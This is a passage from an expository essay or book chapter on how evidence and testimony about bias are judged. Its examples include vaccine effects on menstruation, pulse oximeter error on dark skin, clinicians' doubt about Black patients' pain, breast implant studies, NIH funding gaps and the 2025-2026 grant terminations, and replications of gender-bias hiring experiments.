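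Ljung, Xu and colleagues (2023) were less convinced in *Association between SARS-CoV-2 vaccination and healthcare contacts*. In records of 2.9 million Swedish women, they found almost no link between vaccination and medical visits for menstrual problems before menopause. Women past menopause had a 25 percent higher rate of visits for bleeding between 8 and 90 days after a third dose. But the rate was also 28 percent higher in the first week, when few women would have had time to notice a new problem and get a diagnosis, so something other than the vaccine probably explains part of the difference. However, records of medical visits miss women who bled more than usual but did not seek care.

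The dispute also led researchers to study older vaccines, including flu vaccines, which doctors had been giving for decades. Boniface, Darney and colleagues (2025) found in *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19* that flu vaccination also lengthens the cycle by less than a day.

### An instrument that misreads dark skin

A measurement doesn't always solve the problem, because the instrument may work best on the people its makers had in mind. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates blood oxygen from the light that gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light. If a breathless Black patient has a reading of 94 percent, a nurse who trusts the device over the patient is following a usually sensible practice.

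Michael Lipnick and colleagues note in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* that the first reports of pulse oximeter errors in patients with darker skin appeared nearly forty years ago. In 1990 Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin found that, among patients on ventilators, readings were off by more than four percentage points about a quarter of the time in Black patients and about a tenth of the time in white patients.

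In 2020 the anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas wrote an essay about the old studies, which prompted Michael Sjoding and colleagues to check the records of their own hospital in Michigan. Doctors there had often taken a blood test, which measures oxygen directly, within minutes of an oximeter reading. When the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96 percent, the blood test showed a dangerously low level, under 88 percent, in 11.7 percent of Black patients' tests and 3.6 percent of white patients' tests. In records from 178 other hospitals the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent. Anyone with access to such records could have made the comparison years earlier.

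A nurse who trusted pulse oximeter readings equally for every patient would still have missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This could happen without anyone distrusting Black patients, so an experiment that changed only who was speaking would not have revealed it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about the problem with pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. Its 2013 guidance had suggested testing the devices on at least ten people, two or more of them with dark skin. In January 2025 it proposed much larger tests across the range of skin tones, and a label for devices that perform comparably on all of them. Undark (2025) reported that the FDA would also publish a list of devices that passed its review. But these are recommendations, and in April 2026 the FDA's record of *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*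 (2025) still marked it as a draft, not for implementation.

### Whether doctors believe Black women

In 2017, the day after giving birth by Caesarean section, the tennis player Serena Williams became short of breath. She had a history of blood clots, and told a nurse she needed a particular scan and a blood thinner. By her account in *Vogue*, the nurse thought her pain medicine might be confusing her. She got the scan only after a doctor had examined her legs with ultrasound and found nothing, and it showed clots in her lungs. Her story shows that a patient can be right when the staff doubt her, but not how often that happens or whether the nurse would have believed a white patient.

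*Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) cites a study of an emergency room where 57 percent of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74 percent of white patients, although both groups reported similar pain. In another study it cites, doctors underestimated the pain of 47 percent of Black patients and 33.5 percent of other patients. These figures suggest a wider pattern, but they don't isolate the effect of race, because the patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

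Hoffman and colleagues gave 222 white medical students and residents two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10. The participants also judged statements such as "Black people's skin is thicker than white people's". About half rated at least one of the eleven false statements as possibly, probably or definitely true, although the average participant accepted only about one. Those who accepted more rated the Black patient's pain nearly half a point lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who accepted few rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, and their treatment recommendations showed no bias.

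The white trainees as a whole showed no significant bias against the Black patient, which summaries of the study often leave out. The researchers also could not assign beliefs at random, so something else associated with the beliefs may explain the difference in ratings. In *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment*, Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found that 111 non-white trainees held the false beliefs to a similar degree, but their beliefs did not predict biased ratings.

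Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012), in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others’ Pain*, found that both Black and white Americans, including nurses, assume that Black people feel less pain. They traced this to perceived status rather than dislike of Black people. People who seem to have had a harder life seem tougher, and a doctor who thinks this may believe that he is being respectful.

Underestimating a patient's pain is not quite the same as disbelieving what she says about it. In 2025, Mary Catherine Beach and colleagues reported a computer search of about 13 million clinicians' notes from one American health system for language that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims" or "insists". Under 1 percent of the notes contained such language, but the odds were roughly 30 percent higher when the patient was Black. Some patients give unreliable accounts, and the notes alone can't show which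 doubts were fair.

Research on childbirth has mostly relied on surveys and treatment records. In a 2023 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention survey of about 2,400 American mothers, a fifth of all the mothers and 30 percent of Black mothers reported mistreatment during maternity care, such as staff ignoring requests for help. About 45 percent of all the mothers had held back questions or concerns, and some of these may be cases of what Dotson calls smothering. A 2025 review, *“Morbus Mediterraneus” and its impact on medical care in Germany*, takes its title from a mocking German medical label for patients thought to exaggerate their pain. The review reports that staff in the United States are less likely to assess Black and Hispanic patients' pain adequately after birth.

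Like the vaccine survey, the mothers' survey was weakened by its reliance on memory and on people who had volunteered to answer surveys, but white mothers answered the same questions. Evidence about Black women specifically remains thin, since Hoffman and colleagues reported results by the patient's race and did not test whether a Black woman fares worse than a Black man.

### Silicone breast implants

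Controlled studies sometimes fail to support what many people sincerely report. In the 1980s and early 1990s, thousands of American women said silicone breast implants had given them connective-tissue diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the body. In 1992 the FDA restricted the implants because the manufacturers had not shown the devices were safe. Juries awarded some women millions of dollars, and in 1995 the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy.

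Marcia Angell, then an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, explained how coincidence could produce many cases of illness among women with breast implants. If 1 percent of the 100 million women in the United States had implants, and 1 percent of women had a connective-tissue disease, then 10,000 women would have both by chance alone. Each could truthfully report that she had received implants and fallen ill.

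In 1994 Sherine Gabriel and colleagues compared 749 Minnesota women who had breast implants with 1,498 women of similar age who did not. Five women with implants and ten without developed a connective-tissue disease, the same rate in both groups. With so few cases, the study could not rule out that implants nearly tripled the risk. Larger studies mostly found little or no increase, and in 1999 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, found no convincing evidence that implants cause these diseases. A few later studies have reported modest associations. Since 2021 the FDA has required a warning that some patients report fatigue and joint pain, though nobody has established the cause.

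Doctors later confirmed a different danger from breast implants, a rare cancer of the immune system called anaplastic large-cell lymphoma. A 1997 case report described a woman with this cancer next to her implant, and more cases followed. In 2018 Mintsje de Boer and colleagues found in Dutch records that 32 of 43 women with this lymphoma in the breast had an implant on that side, compared with 1 of 146 women with other breast lymphomas. The risk to a woman with implants is low, about 1 in 7,000 by age 75, and most cases have involved textured implants. In 2019 Allergan recalled its textured implants at the FDA's request.

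A handful of cases of this lymphoma was enough to raise the alarm because it otherwise hardly ever occurs in the breast. Thousands of reports of arthritis were much weaker evidence because arthritis is common. The lymphoma finding did not show that the women who blamed implants for their lupus were right, since it concerned another disease.

### Prudent doubt and dismissal

A woman can reliably report that her period was heavier than usual, but she is much less able to tell whether the vaccine caused it. A doctor can doubt that cause without suggesting that she imagined the bleeding. Experts who blamed stress went beyond doubt and made their own claim about the cause, with no more data than she had for hers.

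A careful skeptic can also say what evidence would change her mind, and will accept it if it arrives. Gabriel's team compared women with and without implants, and Ljung's examined the records of 2.9 million women. Both teams took the reports seriously enough to test them, though the results largely went against the reports. People who dismiss such reports say only that no study exists, whether or not anyone has tried to do one.

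Anyone who doubts a report should also consider the harm a mistake would do. If a nurse isn't sure whether to believe a breathless patient or an oximeter, a blood test can settle it within minutes. Ignoring a possible side effect can also harm patients. Lee and colleagues describe a study of epidural injections in which 31 women past menopause told their doctors about bleeding afterwards. Thirteen had a biopsy of the uterus, an often painful procedure, and all the results were benign. The researchers could find no patient leaflet that mentioned bleeding as a possible effect.

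Volunteers in the COVID-19 vaccine trials were already filling in daily diaries, and many had been randomly given a placebo. Adding a question about periods for two months would have taken little extra effort and provided the comparison that Edelman and colleagues later had to assemble from phone app data.

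## How a research topic gets classed as special interest

Researchers have to propose a study, get it funded and publish it. At each step, people may suspect bias because of the subject as well as the researcher. They may assume that a study of memory or cartilage serves everybody but a study of racism at work serves the people who complain of racism, and so see anyone who chooses to study racism as partisan.

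### What scholars of race report

Between September 2019 and May 2020, a Latina researcher in psychology and management interviewed 51 American scholars, 31 of color and 20 white, about their work on racial issues in those fields. She asked them to describe a time they had presented their research and to say whether they had ever faced skepticism.

Eighty-seven percent of the scholars of color described at least one challenge to their objectivity. Some listeners doubted that what the scholars studied existed. One interrupted a panel on discrimination to say that stereotyping wasn't real. More than three-quarters of the scholars had heard, more or less openly, that an agenda lay behind their work, and over half had faced objections to their methods. Reviewers often wanted a white control group in studies of minority participants or asked how the findings would generalize, a question one scholar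 said nobody asks about mostly white samples.

One tenured man among them taught about both gender and race. He thought people trusted him on gender because he was speaking against his own interest, but on race he sensed them wondering, "what's in it for him?" But the white scholars reported such challenges much less often, even about their work on race, and scholars of color reported fewer about their work on other subjects. As in the experiments on me-search, the suspicion seems to depend on both who the researcher is and what they study, and researchers can change only what they study.

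Some scholars avoided the subject of racism. One moved to social class, which an adviser could relate to, and another turned down an invitation to give a job talk because the thought of discussing racism in front of academics was so unnerving. Others kept the subject but softened their language, sometimes writing "bias" where they meant "racism". Some prepared for every possible question or learned more advanced statistics because, as one put it, "It's hard to argue with numbers." Ida B. Wells relied on the *Tribune*'s lists of lynchings for much the same reason. The extra checking probably improves the research. But when scholars drop a subject, critics can later point out that there is little research on it.

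The interviewer and two colleagues then looked for signs of this softening in 1,688 abstracts about race from 26 psychology and management journals, using a program to count certain kinds of words. Words about power, such as "abuse" and "control", made up 3.07 percent of the text when the lead author was a scholar of color and 3.56 percent when the lead author was white. Lead authors of color also used more positive words, but no fewer negative ones.

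The average abstract had 164 words, so the gap in power words is less than one word per abstract. The two groups may also simply write about different topics, such as ethnic pride and police violence. A better test would analyze the specialist journals on race and culture, which published more than a third of the abstracts, separately from the general ones, because authors in the *Journal of Black Psychology* should have less need to reassure white reviewers.

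The interviews have weaknesses too. The interviewer found people partly through her own professional networks, and scholars who had a bad experience may be more willing to talk. Most of the 51 were graduate students, and audiences question graduate students hard on any subject. The interviews also give only the scholars' side of each exchange. One scholar considered it a challenge when someone remarked that the effects were very small and concerned only some white people. That remark may have been fair, and white scholars may hear the same remark and forget it.

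### Subjects and money at the National Institutes of Health

Unlike the interviews, records at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, include rejected applications. According to the University of Kansas' *KU study finds race, not gender, is key factor in NIH awards* (2016), a team led by the economist Donna Ginther found in 2011 that Black applicants were 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win an R01, the NIH's standard grant for projects that researchers propose themselves. The gap remained after the team allowed for differences in training, employers and publications. Applications with equally good review scores were equally likely to be funded, so the gap had opened before the final decision. In a later study, Ginther found that white women were slightly more likely than men to win funding, and concluded that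 any disadvantage for women of color came from race and not gender.

From 2011 to 2015, NIH funded 17.7 percent of applications from white scientists and 10.7 percent of those from Black scientists. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) examined 157,549 applications from those years to see whether the subject of the research could explain the gap. They used a program to sort the applications into 150 topics by their wording. More than a third of the Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, marked by words such as "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent". Six of the eight had below-average award rates, and white scientists who worked on these topics also won fewer grants, as we would expect if the subject itself lowered the chance of funding.

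The topic with the lowest award rate (7.5 percent) concerned ovaries and fertility, and the one with the highest (28.7 percent) concerned the sense of smell. Hoppe and colleagues found that grants on topics with the lowest award rates typically led to more influential papers, judged by citations, than grants on topics with the highest. This suggests that reviewers did not have good reason to expect less from those topics.

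Topic explained only a small part of the racial gap, however. Review committees first choose about half of the applications to discuss. Black scientists were 8.6 percentage points less likely to get that far, and adjusting for topic reduced that difference only to 8.2 points. Among the applications that committees did discuss, topic accounted for 21 percent of the gap in awards. Some people apply that figure to the whole gap, but most of the gap arises at the first stage.

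Michael Lauer, an NIH official who had worked on that study, then reanalyzed its data and blamed the institutes rather than the reviewers. NIH awards grants through 24 institutes and centers, each with its own budget. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) covers 96,697 applications that NIH was seeing for the first time. Fifteen topics made up half of the Black scientists' applications. Reviewers chose 47.2 percent of the applications on these topics for discussion, compared with 45.8 percent of the rest, and gave the two groups nearly identical scores. Yet NIH funded 8.2 percent of the applications on these topics and 8.8 percent of the rest.

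That difference disappeared once Lauer and colleagues adjusted for the share of applications each institute funded. The National Eye Institute funded 15.5 percent and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities 6.2 percent. So reviewers did not penalize the topics, but Congress and NIH may still have given them too little money when dividing the budget. I doubt that suspicion of special interests explains much of this, because the institutes for cancer and arthritis funded about as small a share as the one for minority health. Adjusting for award rates also reduced the estimated effect of an applicant's race by only 14 percent.

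### Hiding the applicant's name

If the subject explains so little, reviewers may be responding to the applicant. In a 2019 study, Patrick Forscher and colleagues tested this by putting names suggesting a Black or white man or woman on 48 real R01 proposals and asking 412 scientists to review three each. They found little or no bias by race or gender. Hoppe and colleagues objected that the sample was small and included only funded proposals, leaving out weaker ones, which give reviewers more room for doubt.

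NIH ran a larger trial that hid names instead of changing them. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 400 past applications from Black scientists, 400 from white scientists matched on earlier scores, field, career stage and other factors, and 400 more randomly chosen applications from white scientists. Staff spent two to eight hours removing names, employers and other clues to identity from each application. Three reviewers then scored the original and three others scored the redacted version, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

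| Applicants | Identity shown | Identity hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Hiding the applicants' identities left the Black scientists' scores almost unchanged and made the white scientists' scores worse, which cut the gap roughly in half. This looks more like extra credit for white applicants, perhaps because reviewers knew their reputations or universities, than too little credit for Black applicants. If reviewers had been marking Black applicants down because of their race, hiding it should have improved their scores. Fricker doesn't count a single case of extra credit as an injustice, but grant money is limited, so extra credit for one applicant can mean that another doesn't get a grant.

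The evidence for this reading is modest. In the comparison Nakamura and colleagues planned in advance, with the matched applicants, the difference between the effects on Black and white scores was not statistically significant (p = .17), though it was significant in the secondary comparison with the random group. The drop could also occur because leaders in a technique may rely on their names instead of describing it, so removing the names removes information from their applications. Reviewers could still identify the applicant or research group in about a fifth of the redacted reviews.

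Half of the racial gap remained after redaction. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) found in *NIH peer review* that reviewers' scores on separate criteria completely accounted for the racial gap in overall scores. The gap therefore arises when reviewers judge the parts of an application, rather than when they combine those judgments.

### Research on gender

Cislak, Formanowicz and Saguy (2018), in *Bias against research on gender bias*, compared 355 empirical articles on gender bias with 691 on racial bias, all from 2008 to 2015. The articles on gender appeared in journals with a lower average impact factor (2.09 against 2.58), a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. Forty percent of them had funding, compared with 45 percent of the articles on race. The share of women among the authors made no significant difference to either result, so the subject seems to matter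 more than the researchers' gender.

But the funding gap was statistically significant only when Cislak and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as whether a study used numbers or interviews. They also had no data on failed applications, so they couldn't rule out that scholars of gender applied less often. Studies of race may need grants more because diverse samples cost more to recruit. Comparing gender with race also can't show whether either subject does worse than other topics, such as memory. If editors and funders penalize both as special interests, the penalty appears to be smaller for research on race.

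Academics also tend to get lower research scores in fields with more women. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* (James, Buelow and colleagues, 2024) uses the scores that expert panels in New Zealand gave to every research-active university academic. It estimates that in 2018 a 50-year-old man could expect 452 points out of 700 in a field three-quarters male, such as physics, and 411 in one three-quarters female, such as nursing. A woman of the same age could expect 433 in the first field and 359 in the second. In a smaller sample from one university, fields with more women still scored lower after the researchers adjusted for how much people published.

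Being in nursing thus puts men at a disadvantage too, though a smaller one than women face. This doesn't show that anyone undervalues nursing because women do it. Different panels judged different fields, and many nurses and teachers come to research after a first career, either of which could help explain the disadvantage.

A narrow-sounding label may also make research seem less valuable. Brown, Smith and Rossmann (2022), in *"Broad" Impact*, asked people familiar with psychology to rate journals by their titles. They found evidence of a bias toward men, but participants also saw less merit in a journal about men than in another specialist journal.

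### The grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the US government began to class research topics openly. According to CSPI's *NIH Grants Termination*, new NIH directives called for ending grants and refusing applications on disfavored topics, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), gender identity, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19. CSPI is a consumer group on the researchers' side of the lawsuit that followed.

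Officials often found the grants by searching for words. That month, staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences, checked existing grants against a list that included "women" and "female" but not "men" or "male". A match led to a closer look, not automatic cancellation, but the choice of words made women a special subject and men the default. Elsewhere, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, used DEI keywords and the chatbot ChatGPT, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

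The cuts ended hundreds of NIH grants. One scientist who sued, Brittany Charlton of Harvard, lost nearly $16 million, according to The Nation's Health. She had been studying how anti-LGBTQ+ laws affect depression and suicide among LGBTQ+ young people and their peers, and why lesbians' birth outcomes differ from other women's.

Officials who choose grants by subject can affect some groups of researchers more than others without looking at applicants' names. In Lauer's data, Black scientists submitted 3.4 percent of the applications on the 15 topics they favored most and 1.7 percent of all applications. If the directives mainly affected topics like these, Black scientists' share of the affected applicants was about twice their share of all applicants, although over 96 percent of those affected were not Black.

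### Is the research itself partisan?

The administration's reason was that the research itself was partisan. In its standard termination letters, NIH said that studies built on "artificial and non-scientific categories", including equity goals, added little knowledge, and that DEI studies were often used to justify unlawful discrimination. In a 2025 order against "woke AI", the administration also demanded that AI models be neutral.

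Some of this is worth considering. An elected government may prefer some subjects to others, and even the value-free ideal allows values to guide the choice of topic. Some of the canceled programs existed to bring underrepresented groups into science, and a person can object to favoring groups without doubting any research finding. Some scholars of race and gender, like some scholars in other fields, would surely not accept evidence against their views.

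But to show that a study is partisan, a critic has to look at how its researchers would handle an unwelcome result. Charlton's comparison could have found that the laws made no difference to young people's mental health. A keyword search can't distinguish such a study from one with a fixed conclusion, or even reliably find studies of race and gender. Senator Ted Cruz's committee included a project on the evolution of mint plants in its list of supposedly ideological NSF grants. The project's description used "diversify" about plants and mentioned a young female scientist on the team.

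In spring 2025 the White House also told NIH to study regret among people who had undergone gender transition. If gender identity is not a scientific subject, then regret about transition isn't one either. This study differed from the ones officials cut in the answer they expected from it. They may have thought they were correcting a bias in earlier research, but then they would have needed to show that bias in the studies they cut.

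### The court rulings

In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled that the terminations of NIH grants before him were "void and illegal". Waldman (2025) reports in *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal* that he called them racial discrimination and discrimination against LGBTQ people.

According to the ACLU's *APHA v. NIH Stipulation Agreement*, a summary by lawyers for the researchers, the Supreme Court held two months later that his court probably had no jurisdiction over the terminated grants, but it did not suspend his finding that the directives were unlawful. The government's appeal against that finding was still pending in March 2026. In a separate settlement in December 2025, NIH agreed to put stalled applications through its ordinary peer review, but it did not promise to fund them. *Legal Actions Yield Positive Results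 for NIH Grantees* (Seger, 2026) gives the deadline as July 31, 2026.

In May 2026 another judge ruled that the Department of Government Efficiency had acted unlawfully and "blatantly used" race and gender to choose which grants to terminate. On November 16, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal over grants to University of California researchers from NSF and the National Endowment for the Humanities, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026). That left in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that the cuts probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The justices did not say whether they agreed with the ruling, which binds only federal courts in the western states.

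Seventeen researchers make the same charge against NIH in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a class action filed in San Francisco in September. According to Law360's *NIH Grant Terminations Violate First Amendment, Court Told*, they argue that NIH ended grants to suppress "disfavored" viewpoints on subjects including gender identity and climate change.

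## How readers' own position affects what evidence they accept

People who judge a study of discrimination also have a sex, a race and often a career that the findings concern. The experiments on me-search mostly compared researchers, but psychologists have also given readers the same evidence and compared their responses.

The evidence they used most was a hiring experiment. In *Science faculty's subtle gender biases favor male students* (2012), Moss-Racusin, Dovidio and colleagues sent 127 biology, chemistry and physics professors a student's decent but not outstanding application for a job as laboratory manager. Half the professors received it under the name John and half under the name Jennifer, with no other differences. On average, the professors rated John's competence at just over 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 and Jennifer's at 3.3, and would have paid him $30,238 and her $26,508. Female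 professors favored John as much as male professors did, and professors of both sexes liked Jennifer better, so hostility doesn't explain the result.

### One abstract, two kinds of reader

Handley, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *The Quality of Evidence Revealing Subtle Gender Biases in Science*, asked whether men and women would judge this research equally favorably. The team included Moss-Racusin, whose own work was being judged. Participants read the abstract and rated it from 1 to 6 on four questions, including how important the findings were and how far they agreed with the interpretation.

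The team ran the first experiment on 205 American adults online and the second on 205 professors at Montana State University. The third, with 303 adults online, used a different abstract. It described a study in which graduate students rated conference papers higher when the author seemed to be a man. Half the participants read the real abstract, and half read a version the team had altered to report no bias.

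| Readers | What the abstract reported | Men's rating | Women's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults online | Bias against women | 4.25 | 4.66 |
| Professors in STEM | Bias against women | 4.02 | 4.80 |
| Professors in other fields | Bias against women | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| Adults online, different study | Bias against women | 3.65 | 3.86 |
| Adults online, different study | No bias | 3.83 | 3.59 |

In science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the fields the abstract was about, men rated it about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower than women did (d = 0.74). Outside STEM, there was no gap between men and women. The men in STEM still rated the abstract above the midpoint of the scale, so on the whole they did not reject it.

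Handley and colleagues concluded that men in STEM were unusually harsh, not that women in STEM were unusually generous. Men in STEM rated the abstract 0.53 points lower than men in other fields, a significant difference. Women in STEM rated it 0.26 points higher than women in other fields, which was not significant. But the comparison included only 87 women, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size, so women in STEM may also have been unusually generous.

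In the third experiment, women preferred the abstract that reported bias and men preferred the one that didn't. None of the separate gaps between men and women was statistically significant, and the overall pattern only just was (p = .046). Ian Handley, who led the research, told Inside Higher Ed that women were less receptive than men to research finding no bias. The team could not say which sex was closer to the truth, because it had no comparison group outside the two sexes.

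In the first two experiments, the researchers also changed the first author's name, so some people read an abstract by "Karen" and others read the same abstract by "Brian". Readers did not rate Brian's version higher. Few other experiments have tested whether changing the speaker affects how people judge research about discrimination.

### Threatened, or just surprised?

Handley and colleagues suggested that evidence of bias threatens men in STEM, who might lose an advantage if universities acted on it. They found some signs of this threat in a survey of the same professors but did not measure it directly.

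Readers can also disagree without protecting any interest. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that science professors favor men, perhaps because she has seen it happen, and a man thinks the chance is 20 percent. Both think the study's result is four times as likely if professors favor men as if they don't. Her estimate rises to 86 percent and his to 50, so they still disagree even though they gave the study the same weight. If the result surprises him so much that he suspects a flaw and treats it as only twice as likely, his estimate rises to just 33 percent. Some suspicion is reasonable, since surprising results are wrong more often than expected ones. The ratings don't show whether a reader reasoned like this man or felt threatened, because nobody asked readers what they had believed beforehand.

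Shanks, Coles and Yeo (2024), in *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence*, repeated the test on more than 1,100 members of the public. Each participant also rated a second abstract, which in two of the three experiments was about memory training, so the researchers could check whether men rate everything more harshly. Men rated the abstract on gender bias 4.46 and women 4.52, a gap of about 1 percent of the scale, compared with about 6 percent in the earlier experiments.

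Shanks and colleagues then pooled all eleven experiments on the question, with more than 3,500 participants. Men gave the lower rating in ten of them, but the average gap was small (d of about 0.2). There is probably a real difference between men and women among the public, but it is too small to predict an individual's rating well.

The large gap in STEM still depends on 66 men and 38 women at one university, because the later study did not test professors. Shanks and colleagues suspect the gap was a false positive. I would not rely on the finding until someone repeats it at several universities.

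Readers' opinions seem to matter more than their sex. In *Moral commitment to gender equality increases (mis)perceptions of gender bias in hiring*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ran five of the eleven experiments and also measured how far participants saw gender equality as a moral cause. People who were more committed to it rated the evidence that employers favor men more highly, and once the researchers accounted for this commitment, participants' sex no longer predicted their ratings. Similarly, Dr. Lohr's credibility depended on what readers already thought of vegans.

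PsyPost's *Misreading the data* reports, however, that the most committed participants were no more distrustful than others of unwelcome evidence that employers favored women, which surprised one of the researchers.

### People who feel objective

Readers rarely notice these influences on themselves, though they can see them in other people. The psychologist Emily Pronin calls this the bias blind spot, and Princeton Alumni Weekly describes her finding that people think of themselves as objective and of others as biased.

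Knowing about bias does little to protect people from it. In three large studies, Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, especially if they were among those who believed most strongly that such biases exist. A scholar who has spent years documenting prejudice may therefore be no better at spotting her own. The difference faded when participants predicted their own and other people's behavior at the same time, which offers a simple remedy.

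Scientists, too, tend to overlook their own biases. In the survey behind *Biases in ecological research*, respondents thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's in the same field. The gap was twice as large in men as in women, and twice as large in senior scientists as in those starting out. Some senior scientists may have learned to avoid beginners' mistakes, but they can't nearly all be less biased than their typical colleague.

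Feeling objective might also change what people do. In *I think it, therefore it's true*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) prompted some participants to think of themselves as objective before making a hiring decision, and those participants discriminated more by gender. The effect was strongest in people who already held stereotyped beliefs or had been led by the experimenters to think of stereotypes. Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation is that people who feel objective treat believing something as a reason to act on it.

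That explanation may be wrong. Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, tried the same thing with young and old applicants. They found more discrimination against the old whether they prompted people to think of themselves as objective or as biased. Perhaps any question about one's own fairness increases discrimination, at least for a few minutes in a laboratory. Small experiments with prompts of this kind have also often failed to replicate.

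People's blind spot for their own bias is better established, and it affects who seems partisan. A listener who assumes he is neutral will look for bias only in the speaker, as Sullivan & Cromwell did when it asked Judge Motley to step aside.

### John and Jennifer again

The men who doubted the hiring experiment may have had good reason. Nathan Honeycutt, Lee Jussim and two colleagues repeated it three times, with the same application and the same two names, on about 1,100 professors at 55 American universities. In *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants*, they report that professors consistently favored Jennifer, though by less than the professors in the original experiment had favored John.

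The journal *Meta-Psychology* accepted the four researchers' plan before they collected any data and agreed to publish whatever they found. The four also disagreed about what would happen, as Jussim explains in *REVERSAL* (2025), a post in his newsletter, Unsafe Science. Akeela Careem expected the original result to hold but be somewhat smaller, Neil Lewis expected it to shrink a lot, and Honeycutt expected it not to hold. Their disagreement was a good safeguard against the blind spot, because each of them had a colleague looking for the mistakes they would miss.

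Jussim concludes that men's skepticism about such studies "was justified". It was justified in that the original was a single study of 127 people and deserved less fame than it got. (Jussim counts more than 4,500 citations, and the Obama White House invited its lead author.) But women and men outside STEM read the same abstract, which gave the sample size, and judged it more favorably. If the men in STEM had been reacting only to the small sample, the others should have reacted too. The men in STEM could therefore have been right to doubt the study and still have doubted it for a poor reason.

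The 2012 result may also have been right when Moss-Racusin and colleagues reported it. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap in competence ratings as large as theirs (p < .001), although journals favor striking results. Professors may have changed over the following decade, partly because of studies like this one, and some may have recognized the names John and Jennifer from the original study.

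In *Reversing Bias Rather Than Eliminating It*, the evolutionary psychologist Stewart-Williams reports a study by Deborah Wu and Nilanjana Dasgupta that would fit a change in attitudes. In 2020 and 2021 they sent the same CV to 796 tenured biology and chemistry professors, under names that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The professors rated the research records of women and Black candidates more highly and were more willing to give them tenure. Wu and Dasgupta suspect that the result reflects the period just after the murder of George Floyd, when universities were urging fairness. They warn that it may not hold under the hostile federal policies of 2025, though Stewart-Williams guesses that it would.

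Some recent experiments do find bias in favor of men. In a 2019 experiment led by the psychologist Asia Eaton, physicists favored men over women with the same CV. Moss-Racusin told the journalist Katie Langin that the experiment was important because it varied race as well as gender. In *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists* (2020), Begeny, Ryan, Moss-Racusin and colleagues found that managers in veterinary medicine judged an employee more competent under a man's name and advised paying him $3,475 more, a gap of 8 percent.

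### Where women in science are at a disadvantage

People can pick single experiments to support almost any view, so a review of all the evidence by researchers who disagree is worth more. The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams had long argued that academic science treats women mostly fairly. They spent five years reviewing the evidence from 2000 to 2020 with the economist Shulamit Kahn, who had published opposing claims. In 2023 the three agreed on the following conclusions about tenure-track professors.

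| Area | Agreed finding |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Advantage for women |
| Grants | No difference |
| Journal acceptances | No difference |
| Recommendation letters | No difference |
| Teaching ratings | Bias against women |
| Salaries | Bias against women |

The salary gap between men and women was 3.6 percent after adjusting for rank, age, field and similar factors, compared with the 18 percent that people often quote. Much of the larger gap arises because men hold more of the senior posts and more often work in fields that pay well. Whether to adjust for all of these factors depends on the question, because if universities are unfairly slow to promote women, adjusting for rank hides that unfairness.

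On hiring, Ceci and Williams (2026), in *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, cite seven experiments with matched CVs or descriptions, six of which favored women. They also cite figures from American research universities. In biology, women earned 45 percent of doctorates, made up 26 percent of applicants for tenure-track jobs, and got 34 percent of the offers. These figures alone don't show a preference for women, because if fewer women apply, those who do may be stronger on average. The experiments avoid this problem but have others. For instance, the candidates in Williams and Ceci's 2015 experiment were all excellent, which left little reason to doubt any of them. But the application that John and Jennifer shared was mediocre by design, and professors in the replication still preferred Jennifer.

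*The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) provides evidence against a general penalty for women. Leslie Ashburn-Nardo and colleagues, again including Moss-Racusin, expected people to judge a female psychologist more harshly than a male one when others could not reproduce her results. Participants read a news story about a successful or failed replication of work by a man or a woman. A failed replication badly damaged the researcher's reputation, equally for both sexes. The team published this result although it contradicted their prediction, as Douglas's standard of objectivity requires of people who have a side.

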